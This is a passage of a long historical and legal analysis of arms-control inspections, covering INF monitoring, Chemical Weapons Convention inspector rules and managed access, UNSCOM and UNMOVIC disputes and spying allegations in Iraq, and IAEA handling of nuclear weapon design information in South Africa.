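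At Magna the Soviet inspectors used simpler tools. The plant was still making rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. Those large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage had to leave by a special road past the Soviet post. Inspectors then used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether the cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. In December 1989 the two governments lowered the length to 3.25 metres, which opened shorter cargo to inspection. The Soviet side could have installed its own imaging system but chose not to. It had less need of one because the plant had stopped producing the missile it was looking for in 1987, and no permitted missile looked like it.

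### How the hosts prepared

American commanders worried about Soviet officers on their bases well before any arrived. According to Harahan, the Joint Chiefs' concern was one reason for placing the On-Site Inspection Agency in the Defense Department. The director of the FBI, which handles counterintelligence inside the United States, chose the inspection agency's Deputy Director for Counterintelligence, one of its three deputy directors.

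In spring 1988 the agency rehearsed inspections at all 31 American sites that the treaty covered. Its own staff played the visitors and spoke Russian, and teams usually went over the whole site twice. The exercises also tested operational security, the practice of keeping routine activity from giving secrets away. Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, later said that it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes then, so that it would be ready for the real inspections. The Soviet Union also held rehearsals.

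At Magna, Hercules put up more than three kilometres of double fence around the area open to monitoring, and all employees and senior managers were trained on the treaty and on security precautions. Lajoie told the local press that escorts would make sure the Soviet inspectors did what they had to, "but no more". The inspectors spoke to clubs and a church congregation around Salt Lake City, always with an escort, but could not visit private homes. An engineer with access to secrets was unlikely to give them away in a church hall, but regular dinners at his house would have given the inspectors a better chance to recruit him.

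Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister who helped negotiate the treaty, wrote in his memoirs that he had not heard a single complaint that inspections had compromised anyone's security. He had an obvious interest in the treaty's reputation, and his remark covers only its first years. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence against spying, because both governments expected some intelligence gathering and a protest from one would have invited a protest from the other. After the first round of visits, Lajoie listed "more knowledge about Soviet forces" among the gains from inspection and hoped it would make relations more predictable.

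## The Chemical Weapons Convention: objections, escorts and approved equipment

American and Soviet inspectors looked for missiles of known size at sites the treaties covered. Chemical weapons are harder to find because a state can make them in an ordinary-looking plant that it has never declared. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore considered more intrusive inspections. In 1984 the United States presented a draft treaty that allowed challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, as Smithson recounts in *Still Rudderless* (1999). Under those terms, a hostile government could have demanded to see an intelligence headquarters by claiming that nerve gas was stored there.

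### Britain's practice inspections

Britain held practice challenge inspections during the negotiations. By November 1990 the government had completed six at its own facilities over two years, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. It wanted to know whether it could demonstrate compliance with a ban and still protect its national security secrets, above all at sensitive sites. An earlier answer, in Hansard (1989), describes the programme as trials at military facilities.

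In July 1990 Britain gave the other negotiators in Geneva a 25-page analysis of the results, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990). CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists two more papers from 1991. One was a report with Germany on two joint practice inspections. The other covered civil chemical plants, where many of the secrets would have belonged to companies.

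The British government still supported challenge inspections after hosting trials of them. In May 1991 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that an effective treaty would need intrusive challenge inspections (Hansard 1991). Britain's experience as a host gives that view some weight.

John R. Walker of the Foreign Office later summarised the lessons at a workshop of 28 experts, whose proceedings Tucker (2002) edited as *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. His first point was that a host can allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive, as long as it limits the access and prepares the site carefully. He also advised hosts to be open wherever they had no specific security concern, because openness builds credibility with the inspectors. A host presumably needs that credibility when it later asks them to stay out of a room. Too much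 help made inspectors suspicious, because they felt that the host was leading them.

Walker's first point is about protecting secrets, and he was an official of the government that ran the trials. It is much less clear that the inspectors would have found a real violation behind the covers. He warned inspectors that they could easily miss important clues. Tucker adds that at least seven other countries had also held trial inspections by 2002, and that all the trials used teams of roughly ten people. A large military or industrial site might need far more, and the workshop's fictional case assumed 30.

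Britain kept practising for challenge inspections after the Convention took effect in April 1997. The Ministry of Defence held the latest in a series of simulated challenge inspections in June 1999, according to Hansard (1999). By then, OPCW inspectors had made 28 routine visits to Britain, 19 of them to current or former defence sites.

### Accepting and refusing inspectors

Under Part II of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW sends its list of proposed inspectors to every member state. States are supposed to confirm each acceptance in writing, but anyone they have not refused within 30 days of acknowledging the list counts as designated. States signed the Convention in 1993, so it had this default four years before the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol did. A state could still stall by not acknowledging the list, although it has a duty to acknowledge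 it immediately.

Within the same 30 days, the state must issue multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. The rule is meant to stop a host from accepting an inspector and then delaying the visa, though Syria later kept OPCW experts out by refusing them visas.

A state must accept enough inspectors for the OPCW to rotate them and to cover for those who are unavailable. If it later objects to someone it has accepted, the objection takes effect only 30 days after the OPCW receives it.

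The ban on removing team members once an inspection has been announced matters because the OPCW tells the host the site and the inspectors' names in the same notice. Suppose a state is secretly making nerve agent at a pesticide plant, and the OPCW announces a visit by a team that includes one specialist in nerve agent production. Under the IAEA's older agreements, a state could still object to the specialist at that point, but under the Convention it cannot.

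The 30-day delay protects the specialist even if the state guesses that an inspection is coming and objects before it is announced. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, many commercial plants get at least 120 hours' notice, and the target of a challenge inspection may get only 12 hours before the team lands. To keep someone off a particular team, a state would have to object about a month ahead, when it cannot know where the team will go or who will be on it.

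This also makes vetting harder for an honest host, which has to judge each inspector without knowing which sites that person will visit. A cautious government therefore has good reason to refuse doubtful candidates early. Tucker's workshop treated such refusals as an ordinary planning problem, noting that a state may have excluded inspectors from certain countries in advance. Tucker gives no figures for how often this has happened. Most of the friction Smithson describes in the Convention's first two years was over equipment and sampling.

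The Director-General must refer refusals to the Executive Council if they leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the OPCW's work. This covers more than the IAEA's clause on repeated refusals. A state could arguably hamper the OPCW's work by rejecting the few inspectors who understood nerve agents, even if it accepted enough generalists to fill the list. The annex does not specify what the Executive Council should do about refusals referred to it.

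If a state has a facility, such as a military base, on another state's territory, only inspectors accepted by both governments may go there.

Inspection teams also cannot quickly add outside experts. Tucker's participants complained that the OPCW had to put skilled linguists from outside its regular staff through the lengthy approval process before they could join a team. In a mock challenge inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard. A team can ask the host for interpreters, but that gives the host a chance to soften or omit an awkward answer. The participants suggested that the OPCW could hire translators to work on documents and recordings remotely, since they would not then need the host's acceptance.

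### Escorts and interviews

As with IAEA inspections, escorts may accompany the team but may not delay or hinder it. They may observe everything the team does to verify compliance. The host's staff do much of the physical work. Inspectors may not operate a plant, so they have to ask the site's representative to run any process they need to see in operation. Host staff also take the photographs, and they normally take the samples while inspectors watch.

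Inspectors may interview anyone who works at the site, but only with a representative of the inspected state present. The state may object to a question it considers irrelevant. If the team leader insists it is relevant, the team puts the question in writing and the state replies. The team can record any refusal in its report. These rules make it less likely that an engineer will give away an unrelated secret by accident, but they also discourage a frightened employee from revealing a violation. Tucker's participants thought people might speak more openly in an informal setting.

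The American act of 1998 that put the Convention into effect, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires an FBI special agent to accompany each visit by an OPCW team. Congress exempted plants that destroy chemical weapons in 2000. The act also bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforce American pollution and workplace safety rules, from accompanying the team. The FBI agent is there because of the foreign visitors, while the ban on regulators presumably protects companies from their own government. A manager who feared a fine for an unrelated breach would have another reason to refuse inspectors entry.

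### Approved equipment

Under START I, escorts could object on arrival to an instrument that might do something unconnected with the inspection. Under the Convention, states have most of that argument before an inspection begins. OPCW staff draw up a list of equipment, and the Conference, where every member state has a seat, approves it. The OPCW keeps and calibrates the instruments, protects them against tampering and attaches identifying documents and devices. At the point of entry, the host may check each item against its approved description and exclude any that doesn't match. It may not reject a matching item because it now thinks the instrument would reveal too much.

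Even this narrow check could take four to six hours if the host examined every item, down to the manufacturer and model number, according to Tucker's workshop. The host could also object to trivial differences. Smithson describes an early inspection in the United States where the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American escorts would not lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because neither would have been approved equipment. On another occasion, officials turned back equipment because the tape sealing it was described as "frangible, fractural, adhesive seals" on the list but as tamperproof on the equipment's label.

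Smithson was a fierce critic of American policy on the Convention, and she relied partly on interviews with unnamed people. She reports that both sides later conceded mistakes and that American escorts became more cooperative, even lending equipment. But in one case she describes, a restriction apparently hid an error. American officials refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing health and safety. She writes that they privately admitted that some containers had never been full and that some agent had evaporated, so weighing would have shown that the American declaration was inaccurate.

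Other governments noticed how the United States restricted inspectors. Russia and South Korea repeated, almost word for word, the American reasons for limiting the tagging and sampling of munitions. India resisted the use of weighing equipment, though Smithson acknowledges that it might have learned of the American practice in some other way. Still, a government that restricts inspectors at home can expect rivals to cite its example when the same inspectors visit them.

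Hosts can also limit what an approved instrument shows. The inspectors' main analytical tool is a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them. The OPCW requires it to run "blinding" software, which withholds part of the result to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Participants at Tucker's workshop heard that there are five levels of blinding and that the host can negotiate which one applies to each inspection. At the strictest level, the screen shows only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the most dangerous agents and their ingredients. At that level, the instrument works as an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed answer.

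This protects a company's recipe well, but the chemist running the test cannot tell which chemical the machine has found, whether the match is exact or partial, or whether the machine is working properly. If she later needs more detail, she cannot easily change the setting and may have to use a second machine. The software also ignores chemicals that are not on the treaty's lists, so a new type of agent would go undetected unless a sample went to an outside laboratory.

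Wasting a test matters because inspectors can run so few. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. The workshop preferred a different safeguard, in which inspectors would see the full result but do all their analysis in front of the host, so that the host would know exactly what they had learned.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

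Part X of the Verification Annex sets out the procedure for challenge inspections, which Britain had been practising for. Any member state may request one at a site in another member state, whether or not that site has been declared. The Director-General draws up a separate list of inspectors for these inspections, chosen from the routine inspectors, and states accept or refuse the people on it under the ordinary rules. A state therefore seems able to accept someone for routine inspections but refuse the same person for challenge inspections.

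No citizen of the requesting state or the inspected state may join the team, so the inspected state does not have to use up objections to keep out the requesting state's citizens. It may still face inspectors from the requesting state's close allies unless it has refused them beforehand.

A host that learns the location 12 hours before the team arrives may take up to 108 hours after the arrival to let inspectors inside, five days in total. Under the INF Treaty, the host had nine hours to get a team to the site after learning where it wanted to go. According to Tucker, the US Defense Department regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right, though others disputed this. An honest host can use the time to find out who owns a building and secure unrelated papers, but a guilty one may be able to use it to remove evidence. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, but they have no right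 to search departing staff or their private cars. The inspection itself may last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

The team and the host then negotiate what the inspectors will see, under the rules of managed access. The text published by the OPCW gives examples of what a host may do:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and pieces of equipment, such as computers
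- log off computers and switch off devices that display data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether the treaty's listed chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present
- have inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of rooms within a building
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site

The host must allow the greatest degree of access, subject to any constitutional property rights or limits on searches. It may act to protect national security but may not use this right to hide a violation. If it covers an object or closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, for example, or let inspectors look in from the doorway. Tucker's workshop gave the example of a pilot plant where most of the team waits at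 the door while one member walks through to check for prohibited weapons or activities, so that only one inspector leaves with a memory of the equipment.

Random selection can protect a large site, but it works poorly when the rooms differ. In the workshop's fictional case, the host let inspectors into five randomly chosen rooms out of the 15 in a research laboratory. If one room held evidence of a violation, the team had a one in three chance of entering it. If three rooms did, the chance of entering at least one was about 74%. Several participants wanted inspectors to walk past all 15 rooms with the doors open and then choose five. The team could use its expertise to pick rooms that looked out of place, but the host would have to let it glance into every room. Participants thought purely random selection was better suited to places such as rows of identical storage bunkers.

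It is not entirely clear who decides when the host and the inspectors disagree. Tucker's workshop held that a host may use a managed-access technique only if the inspection team agrees, but the Convention describes measures such as covering equipment as the host's right and leaves the extent of access to negotiation. Inspectors cannot remove a cover themselves, so much of their leverage comes from their report, which must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The workshop also rejected the idea that managed access resolves the conflict between secrecy and inspection, because the inspected state requests it and inspectors tend to grow suspicious when a request seems excessive.

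By August 2002, more than five years after the Convention took effect, no state had requested a challenge inspection. Knowledge of managed access at suspect sites at that point therefore came largely from exercises, in which the host was not hiding real chemical weapons. The same techniques can be used during routine visits to many ordinary chemical plants.

### The requesting state's observer

The state that requests a challenge inspection cannot put one of its citizens on the team, but it may send an observer. The observer follows the inspection, can contact the requesting state's embassy throughout and may make recommendations, which the team can reject. The team must keep the observer informed about its findings. The observer brings back part of the risk that the nationality rule removed for the host, because the observer works for the accusing government and, as Tucker points out, does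 not share the inspectors' obligation to protect sensitive information. The workshop's fictional observer was a chemist from the US Defense Department.

The Convention gives the host two ways to limit this risk. The host may refuse the observer, though the inspection report will record the refusal and other governments may draw conclusions from it. Or it may accept the observer but decide how far into the site the observer may go.

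In one British practice inspection, the organisers tested the risk by giving the person playing the observer an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The host team confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. This may have protected the host's secrets, but the observer then called a press conference and accused the host of concealing essential information. Tucker's proceedings recommend that hosts show the observer enough to confirm that the team has done a thorough job, which may be much less than the inspectors see.

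### American grounds for refusing an inspector

The Convention requires no reason for refusing an inspector, but Congress gave the President some guidance. Under the 1998 act, when the President decides whether to object, he must give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that the inspector

- is or has been a member of, or a participant in, a group that has carried out, attempted or assisted terrorism
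- has committed an act that would be a felony under American law
- would pose a risk to the national security or economic well-being of the United States.

These grounds are much looser than those for visiting inspectors in START I, because the President needs only a reasonable belief, not an indictment, conviction or expulsion. The economic well-being ground could cover a chemist who had worked for a foreign competitor of the company due for inspection. Unlike the later American law on IAEA inspectors, the list does not mention nationality, but a President could treat an inspector's citizenship as evidence of a security risk.

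The President also seems free to object on grounds outside this list, since the act's wording bars every court from reviewing an objection "whether made pursuant to this section or otherwise". The rejected inspector has no legal remedy in the United States. The listed grounds may be most useful to government officials as a guide to what to look for when the OPCW's list of inspectors arrives.

An inspector's name also matters legally at the site. If an owner refuses entry, American officials need a warrant, and the U.S. Code requires it to identify the inspectors and the federal employees accompanying them. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* similarly requires the authorisation for an inspection to name the team members and, for a challenge inspection, any observer. A last-minute substitute would presumably need new papers even if the state had already accepted them as an inspector.

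The American act also allows the President to refuse a challenge inspection if it may threaten national security, and it bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. Some officials in the Clinton administration defended the power as standard wording or said that no President would use it. Smithson replied that it cancelled the American duty to accept challenge inspections anywhere in the country, and that other governments could copy it even if the United States never used it. A President willing to refuse inspections would have little need to object to individual inspectors.

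## Iraq: disputes over inspectors' nationality and spying, 1991 to 2003

States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention may refuse an inspector they distrust. Iraq had no such right in the 1990s, because inspections were a condition of the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. In April 1991 Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify this, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq formally accepted the resolution, but it did so under pressure. It had just lost a war, and the Council would not lift the embargo on its oil until inspectors certified that the weapons were gone.

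### Inspectors on loan from governments

Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, became UNSCOM's Executive Chairman in 1997. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), he told the Security Council that it was not for Iraq to dictate who served on his teams or at his headquarters. At talks in Baghdad the following week, he complained that Iraqi escorts had been asking chief inspectors about their colleagues' nationality and expertise, as though Iraq could object to individuals. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, replied that the questions were unofficial and that the escorts were naturally curious after seven years of inspections. The United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) records the exchange. The IAEA would have given a host state an inspector's nationality and expertise in writing before the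 inspector arrived.

UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid, according to the United Nations' (2000) plan for its successor. More than 40 countries were helping it by 1999, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). The loans gave UNSCOM weapons specialists whom the UN did not employ, but these inspectors still depended on governments for their salaries and next postings. The deputy chairman was always an American, as the Los Angeles Times (2000) noted.

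Scott Ritter, an American who became one of UNSCOM's chief inspectors, had been a Marine Corps intelligence officer. He told Sutterlin (1998) in a Yale oral history interview that he had worked for the On-Site Inspection Agency on the INF Treaty from 1988 to 1990. Moscow could tolerate inspectors with that background because its own officers were visiting American bases at the same time. Iraq took the risk of admitting them without getting to inspect anyone in return.

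### Iraq's demand that Americans leave

On 29 October 1997 Aziz wrote that "no individuals of American nationality" could take part in UNSCOM's work inside Iraq, according to the Acronym Institute. His letter gave the ten American inspectors then in the country a week to leave (Los Angeles Times, 1997). It also demanded an end to flights by the American U-2 surveillance aircraft that UNSCOM used, and Butler suspended operations.

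Aziz accused the Americans of spying on sensitive sites. He also argued that they alone were preventing UNSCOM from certifying Iraq's disarmament, and so were keeping the embargo in place. He told reporters that he objected to the commission having become "an American organ", not to Americans as such, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Baghdad Expels Americans; U.N. Team Pulls Out*. Butler answered that Americans made up only 14% of UNSCOM's staff. The news agency IPS reported that six of the about 100 people in its Baghdad office were American.

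The Security Council imposed a travel ban on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections, and Iraq responded on 13 November by ordering the Americans out at once. Butler then withdrew most of his other staff. Continuing with the remaining 86% would have let Iraq choose his team, and Iraq could have used the same method against the British next. The withdrawal left nobody watching the sites. UNSCOM later found no sign that Iraq had put its dual-use equipment to forbidden use while the teams were away, but Iraq had broken the rules by moving some of it out of monitored plants.

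Russia brokered a settlement on 20 November, and the inspectors, including the Americans, returned the next day, according to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*. Iraq gained no right to refuse inspectors, but its complaint did receive some attention. At an emergency meeting, UNSCOM's members recommended that more governments supply experts, "so as to broaden the multinational nature of inspection teams", and that all monitoring staff go through the same training. Butler (1997) forwarded the recommendations to the Security Council in *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman*.

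### Counting Scott Ritter's team

The dispute resumed within two months. Ritter arrived in Baghdad on 11 January 1998 with 15 visiting inspectors. Iraq counted nine Americans, five Britons, a Russian and an Australian in the team of 16. On 12 January they began inspecting seven sites, including the headquarters of one of Iraq's security services. That evening Iraq announced that the team could do no more work until its membership was "more balanced by the equal participation of the permanent members" of the Security Council.

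Butler replied that the day's inspections had involved 44 people from 17 nations, because staff based in Baghdad had joined the visitors. Iraq's ambassador then argued, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 January 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1998), that most of the Baghdad staff had only driven, run equipment or watched the exits. He wrote that only four of them had worked with Ritter's group at the sensitive sites: a Jordanian interpreter, an American and two Frenchmen.

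Both counts could be right, because they measure different things. Adding those four to the 16 visitors gives 20 people, of whom 15, or 75%, were American or British. The same 15 would be 34% of Butler's 44. Butler's earlier figure of 14% was an average for the whole commission, and on Iraq's count Americans alone made up 56% of the visiting team. That average could not reassure a government that cared mostly about who entered its security headquarters. Neither letter gives the nationalities of the six to nine inspectors who entered each security-service site.

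Butler said he chose inspectors for the expertise each site required, but he did not explain in his letter why this mission needed so many Americans and Britons. Iraq's alternative, equal shares for the five permanent members, had little to do with expertise. It would have meant about three people each from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China on a team of 16. China had only recently started contributing staff, according to the British Prime Minister's answer in Hansard (1998).

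Iraq let the inspectors finish at all seven sites that day and stopped them only afterwards, which suggests that it was less worried about what the team would see than about what it would conclude. The ambassador wrote that the embargo would remain as long as the teams kept their current make-up. The Security Council unanimously backed UNSCOM. When Butler repeated in Baghdad that Iraq could not dictate the composition of teams, Aziz did not openly disagree and only said which national and ethnic origins he would prefer.

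Aziz also had a security worry. He refused to give Butler a map of Iraq's presidential sites because he feared enemies could use it to choose military targets. Iran now expresses the same fear about the IAEA's findings.

### What Washington admitted and what newspapers alleged

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, shortly before American and British forces bombed it in Operation Desert Fox. Three weeks later, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had been using UNSCOM. Gellman wrote in the *Post* (*UNSCOM colluded with US*) that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States to eavesdrop, and that Washington had used the results to try to undermine the Iraqi government. He cited unnamed confidants of Annan. The same day, Annan rejected their account of what he believed (*Secretary-General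 Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, United Nations, 1999), and his spokesman said he had no evidence that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence.

American officials admitted part of the story within days. A *Post* article of 8 January, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reported that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's inner circle for nearly three years. American officials said they had done this only in cooperation with UNSCOM, to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons.

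A more serious allegation followed on 2 March, when Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had also placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed and operated, and the antennas picked up messages unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate, sent by microwave between commanders and their units.

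| Claim | UNSCOM's role | Washington's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Americans intercepted the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. | Cooperated, according to Washington. | Confirmed it. |
| The United States used the results to undermine the Iraqi government. | Butler denied any part in such an effort. | Denied misusing the inspections. |
| Americans secretly used inspection teams to listen to the Iraqi military. | Did not know, according to Gellman. | Would not comment directly. |

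The third claim rests on government employees whom Gellman did not name and on documents describing a classified operation. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged intelligence gathering but would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed. He said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM against Iraqi concealment.

The first two claims are harder to separate than the table suggests. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet relaying the *Globe*'s report, quotes Ritter as saying that inspectors knew "a hell of a lot of information about presidential security". It also quotes an American official who said that the same people guarded Saddam Hussein and hid his weapons. If so, a recording that helped UNSCOM find a hidden warhead could also help the United States find him, whatever the inspectors intended.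 The *Globe* noted that a bomb or missile destroyed the home of Saddam's security chief during Desert Fox. This does not prove that UNSCOM's work led the Americans there, since a man in that job would have been an obvious target anyway.

Butler said UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody", according to Global Policy Forum. He could vouch for what UNSCOM had authorised, but not for what American agencies did with their copies of the recordings or, if Gellman's March report was right, for everyone on his own teams.

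Under START I, an escort who suspected that a piece of equipment contained a hidden antenna could have impounded it. UNSCOM's monitoring plan, however, gave it the right to use any relevant technology, and there was no agreed list against which Iraq could check a device.

### Why UNSCOM relied on governments

UNSCOM had good reason to take governments' help, because Iraq had lied to it and inspectors who relied on Iraq's declarations would have missed two weapons programmes. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. It also denied making the nerve agent VX, then admitted to making 260 litres. UNSCOM eventually established that Iraq had made at least 3.9 tonnes.

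To get past Iraq's concealment, UNSCOM needed missile engineers, aerial photographs, sensors and records from the companies that had supplied the country. The UN had few of these, so UNSCOM asked governments for them. With their help, UNSCOM had by 1999 accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported, and had supervised or confirmed the destruction of more than 88,000 filled and unfilled chemical munitions.

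The argument explains why UNSCOM accepted help, but it doesn't justify letting the helpers use what they collected for their own purposes. The U-2 flights raised the same problem openly. Butler told Aziz, accurately, that UNSCOM set the aircraft's tasks and that nothing else could do its job. Aziz objected, also accurately, that an American pilot was flying it for a government threatening to bomb Iraq.

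### How UNMOVIC changed the terms of employment

In January 1999 the Security Council asked a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim how to get inspectors back into Iraq. Its report (Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*) advised the UN to employ more of the staff directly and to recruit from more countries. It also proposed that intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectors. In December the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new body's chairman, Hans Blix, had previously led the IAEA. His plan of April 2000, which the Council approved, turned the panel's advice into rules:

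- Most staff would be UN employees. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them.
- Experts whom governments paid could work for UNMOVIC only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval.
- Extra specialists would come from a roster. They had to complete UNMOVIC's own training before joining it, and would work under UN contracts.
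- Training would cover national sensitivities and how to handle confrontations, as well as weapons technology and safety.
- Governments could pass intelligence only to the chairman or to a single office, whose head would share sensitive items only with people the chairman named.

Blix also appointed no deputy chairman, a post that Americans had always held. Iraq still had no right to object to any inspector, because UNMOVIC inherited all of UNSCOM's powers. Inspectors now formally worked for the UN instead of their governments, but Iraq had to trust that they were loyal to the UN.

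### Whether the reforms worked, and what they cost

UNMOVIC's rule on one-way intelligence would have prohibited the practice that Washington had admitted, a joint operation in which the United States kept the recordings. Under the new terms of employment, governments did not lend and pay the inspectors, so they could not be sure which of their nationals worked for UNMOVIC. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that he knew of seven British nationals working there full-time, but that UNMOVIC had no obligation to say whom it was hiring (Hansard (2002)).

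The rules offered much less protection against secret infiltration. An agent willing to deceive UNSCOM could also sign a UN contract and deceive UNMOVIC, and the plan still expected governments to help supply equipment. The flow of intelligence was also not entirely one-way, because the plan allowed UNMOVIC to ask governments for clarification and to tell them what kind of information would be useful. Asking an intelligence service about a particular warehouse, for example, could give the service some idea of where inspectors planned to go.

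Aziz said in April 2000 that Iraq had no intention of letting inspectors return, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*. UNMOVIC began inspections only in November 2002 and left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. Iraq admitted the inspectors under the threat of war, so their admission is weak evidence that the reforms had reassured the Iraqi government.

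About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the plan acknowledged that knowledge had gone with them. It is hard to tell how much of this loss the reform caused. UNSCOM had been out of Iraq for more than 15 months by then, and many of its staff would probably have returned to their old jobs whatever the UN decided about contracts. The reform did make it harder to keep the rest, since inspectors on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. Blix still expected to hire some of them, because he wanted to preserve what they knew.

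UNMOVIC rebuilt its staff before inspections began. As war approached, it had trained more than 200 recruits and was looking for 80 more, according to The Independent. Training could teach them inspection technique and the contents of UNSCOM's archive, but it could not replace years of questioning the same Iraqi officials. Wide recruitment was at least possible for inspecting missiles and chemical plants. It would have been riskier for inspections involving nuclear weapon designs, because an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons might learn how to build one.

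## Inspectors near nuclear weapon secrets, 1993 to the 2020s

The IAEA could not recruit as widely as UNMOVIC when its inspectors might see the design of a nuclear weapon. It has sent people who already knew how nuclear weapons work, to try to keep such designs from spreading. It also helped the United States and Russia develop an instrument that would let other inspectors check weapon material without learning its secrets.

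### Citizenship as a qualification

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to spread nuclear weapons "directly or indirectly" or to help any other state make them (Mayhew 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this duty logically extends to the IAEA and other multilateral bodies. The Agency's inspectors typically include citizens of more than 100 states without nuclear weapons, so an American official who showed a warhead to a mixed team could be helping the inspectors' home countries build one.

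Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, concludes that inspectors who need access to weapon information will have to come from the five nuclear-weapon states. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who inspected for the IAEA in South Africa, Iraq and Libya. On his reading, nationality can be a reason to admit an inspector, though Iraq and other hosts had used it to keep inspectors out.

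The inspector needs technical training and a security clearance from their own government, as well as citizenship of one of the five nuclear-weapon states. Citizenship alone isn't enough because most French people, for example, know no more about bomb design than most Norwegians. The IAEA does not formally vet or clear its employees, so it can choose only among people whom one of the five governments has already approved.

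### South Africa's dismantled bombs

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. He invited the IAEA to confirm that the programme was over. Teams of about 12 people made three main visits between April and August, according to *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020). Most team members did the Agency's usual work of measuring uranium and checking production records. Someone also had to establish whether the weapons South Africa described were consistent with the uranium it declared, which meant learning how the weapons were designed.

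Article I did not strictly cover this case, because it binds the five nuclear-weapon states, and South Africa had joined the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Kelley relies on the broader principle that nobody should learn how to design a bomb by working for the IAEA. He was the Agency's only employee with a full weapon clearance from his home state. South Africa and the Agency agreed that he would conduct every interview in which design details came up. A Russian contractor with a suitable clearance helped during the June visit.

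Inspectors from states without nuclear weapons examined sites, equipment and materials that did not reveal the weapons' design. Kelley found this arrangement largely satisfactory, but says some of these colleagues "aggressively attempted to elicit information" about the weapons. South Africa also did not allow any inspector to ask about its foreign suppliers or its military delivery systems.

Kelley's clearance also barred him from sharing design information with his employer, the IAEA, so he gave its Director General, Hans Blix, a summary of his findings without the details. Blix therefore had to rely heavily on the judgement of one American and a Russian contractor.

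The team's leader remembered the arrangements differently. PNNL's interviews call him Demetrius, and he is evidently Dimitri Perricos, a Greek IAEA official. He says the South Africans did not want weapon experts to see their design. They offered access to him, as head of the team, and to one person of his choice from a nuclear-weapon state. Blix gave him permission to see the information himself. Because the records were in Afrikaans, which he could not read, he took a Norwegian colleague who had picked up Dutch, a closely related language, while living in Belgium. The two men, neither of them from a nuclear-weapon state, spent about four days in a vault checking the records of each bomb against its surviving parts.

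The two accounts may describe different papers. A list that matches numbered parts to a particular bomb can reveal much less than a drawing, and Kelley confirms that a Norwegian inspector translated the gist of some documents. Their accounts of what South Africa wanted are harder to reconcile. In Kelley's version, it reserved the design for a weapon expert, while in Perricos's it was trying to keep such experts away. Either policy could make sense, because an expert from a nuclear-weapon state would learn little that helped his country build a bomb but would also be best able to understand what was original in South Africa's design.

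Most of the documents that might settle the question are gone. Perricos says his team took truckloads of South Africa's programme records into the desert and burned them so that nobody could use them again. The IAEA kept its own reports in Vienna, gave no copies to member states, and then lost most of them. Staff found some of the missing reports in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. When so few people are allowed to see the evidence, losing one set of files can leave later inspectors dependent on memory.

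### Iraq and Libya

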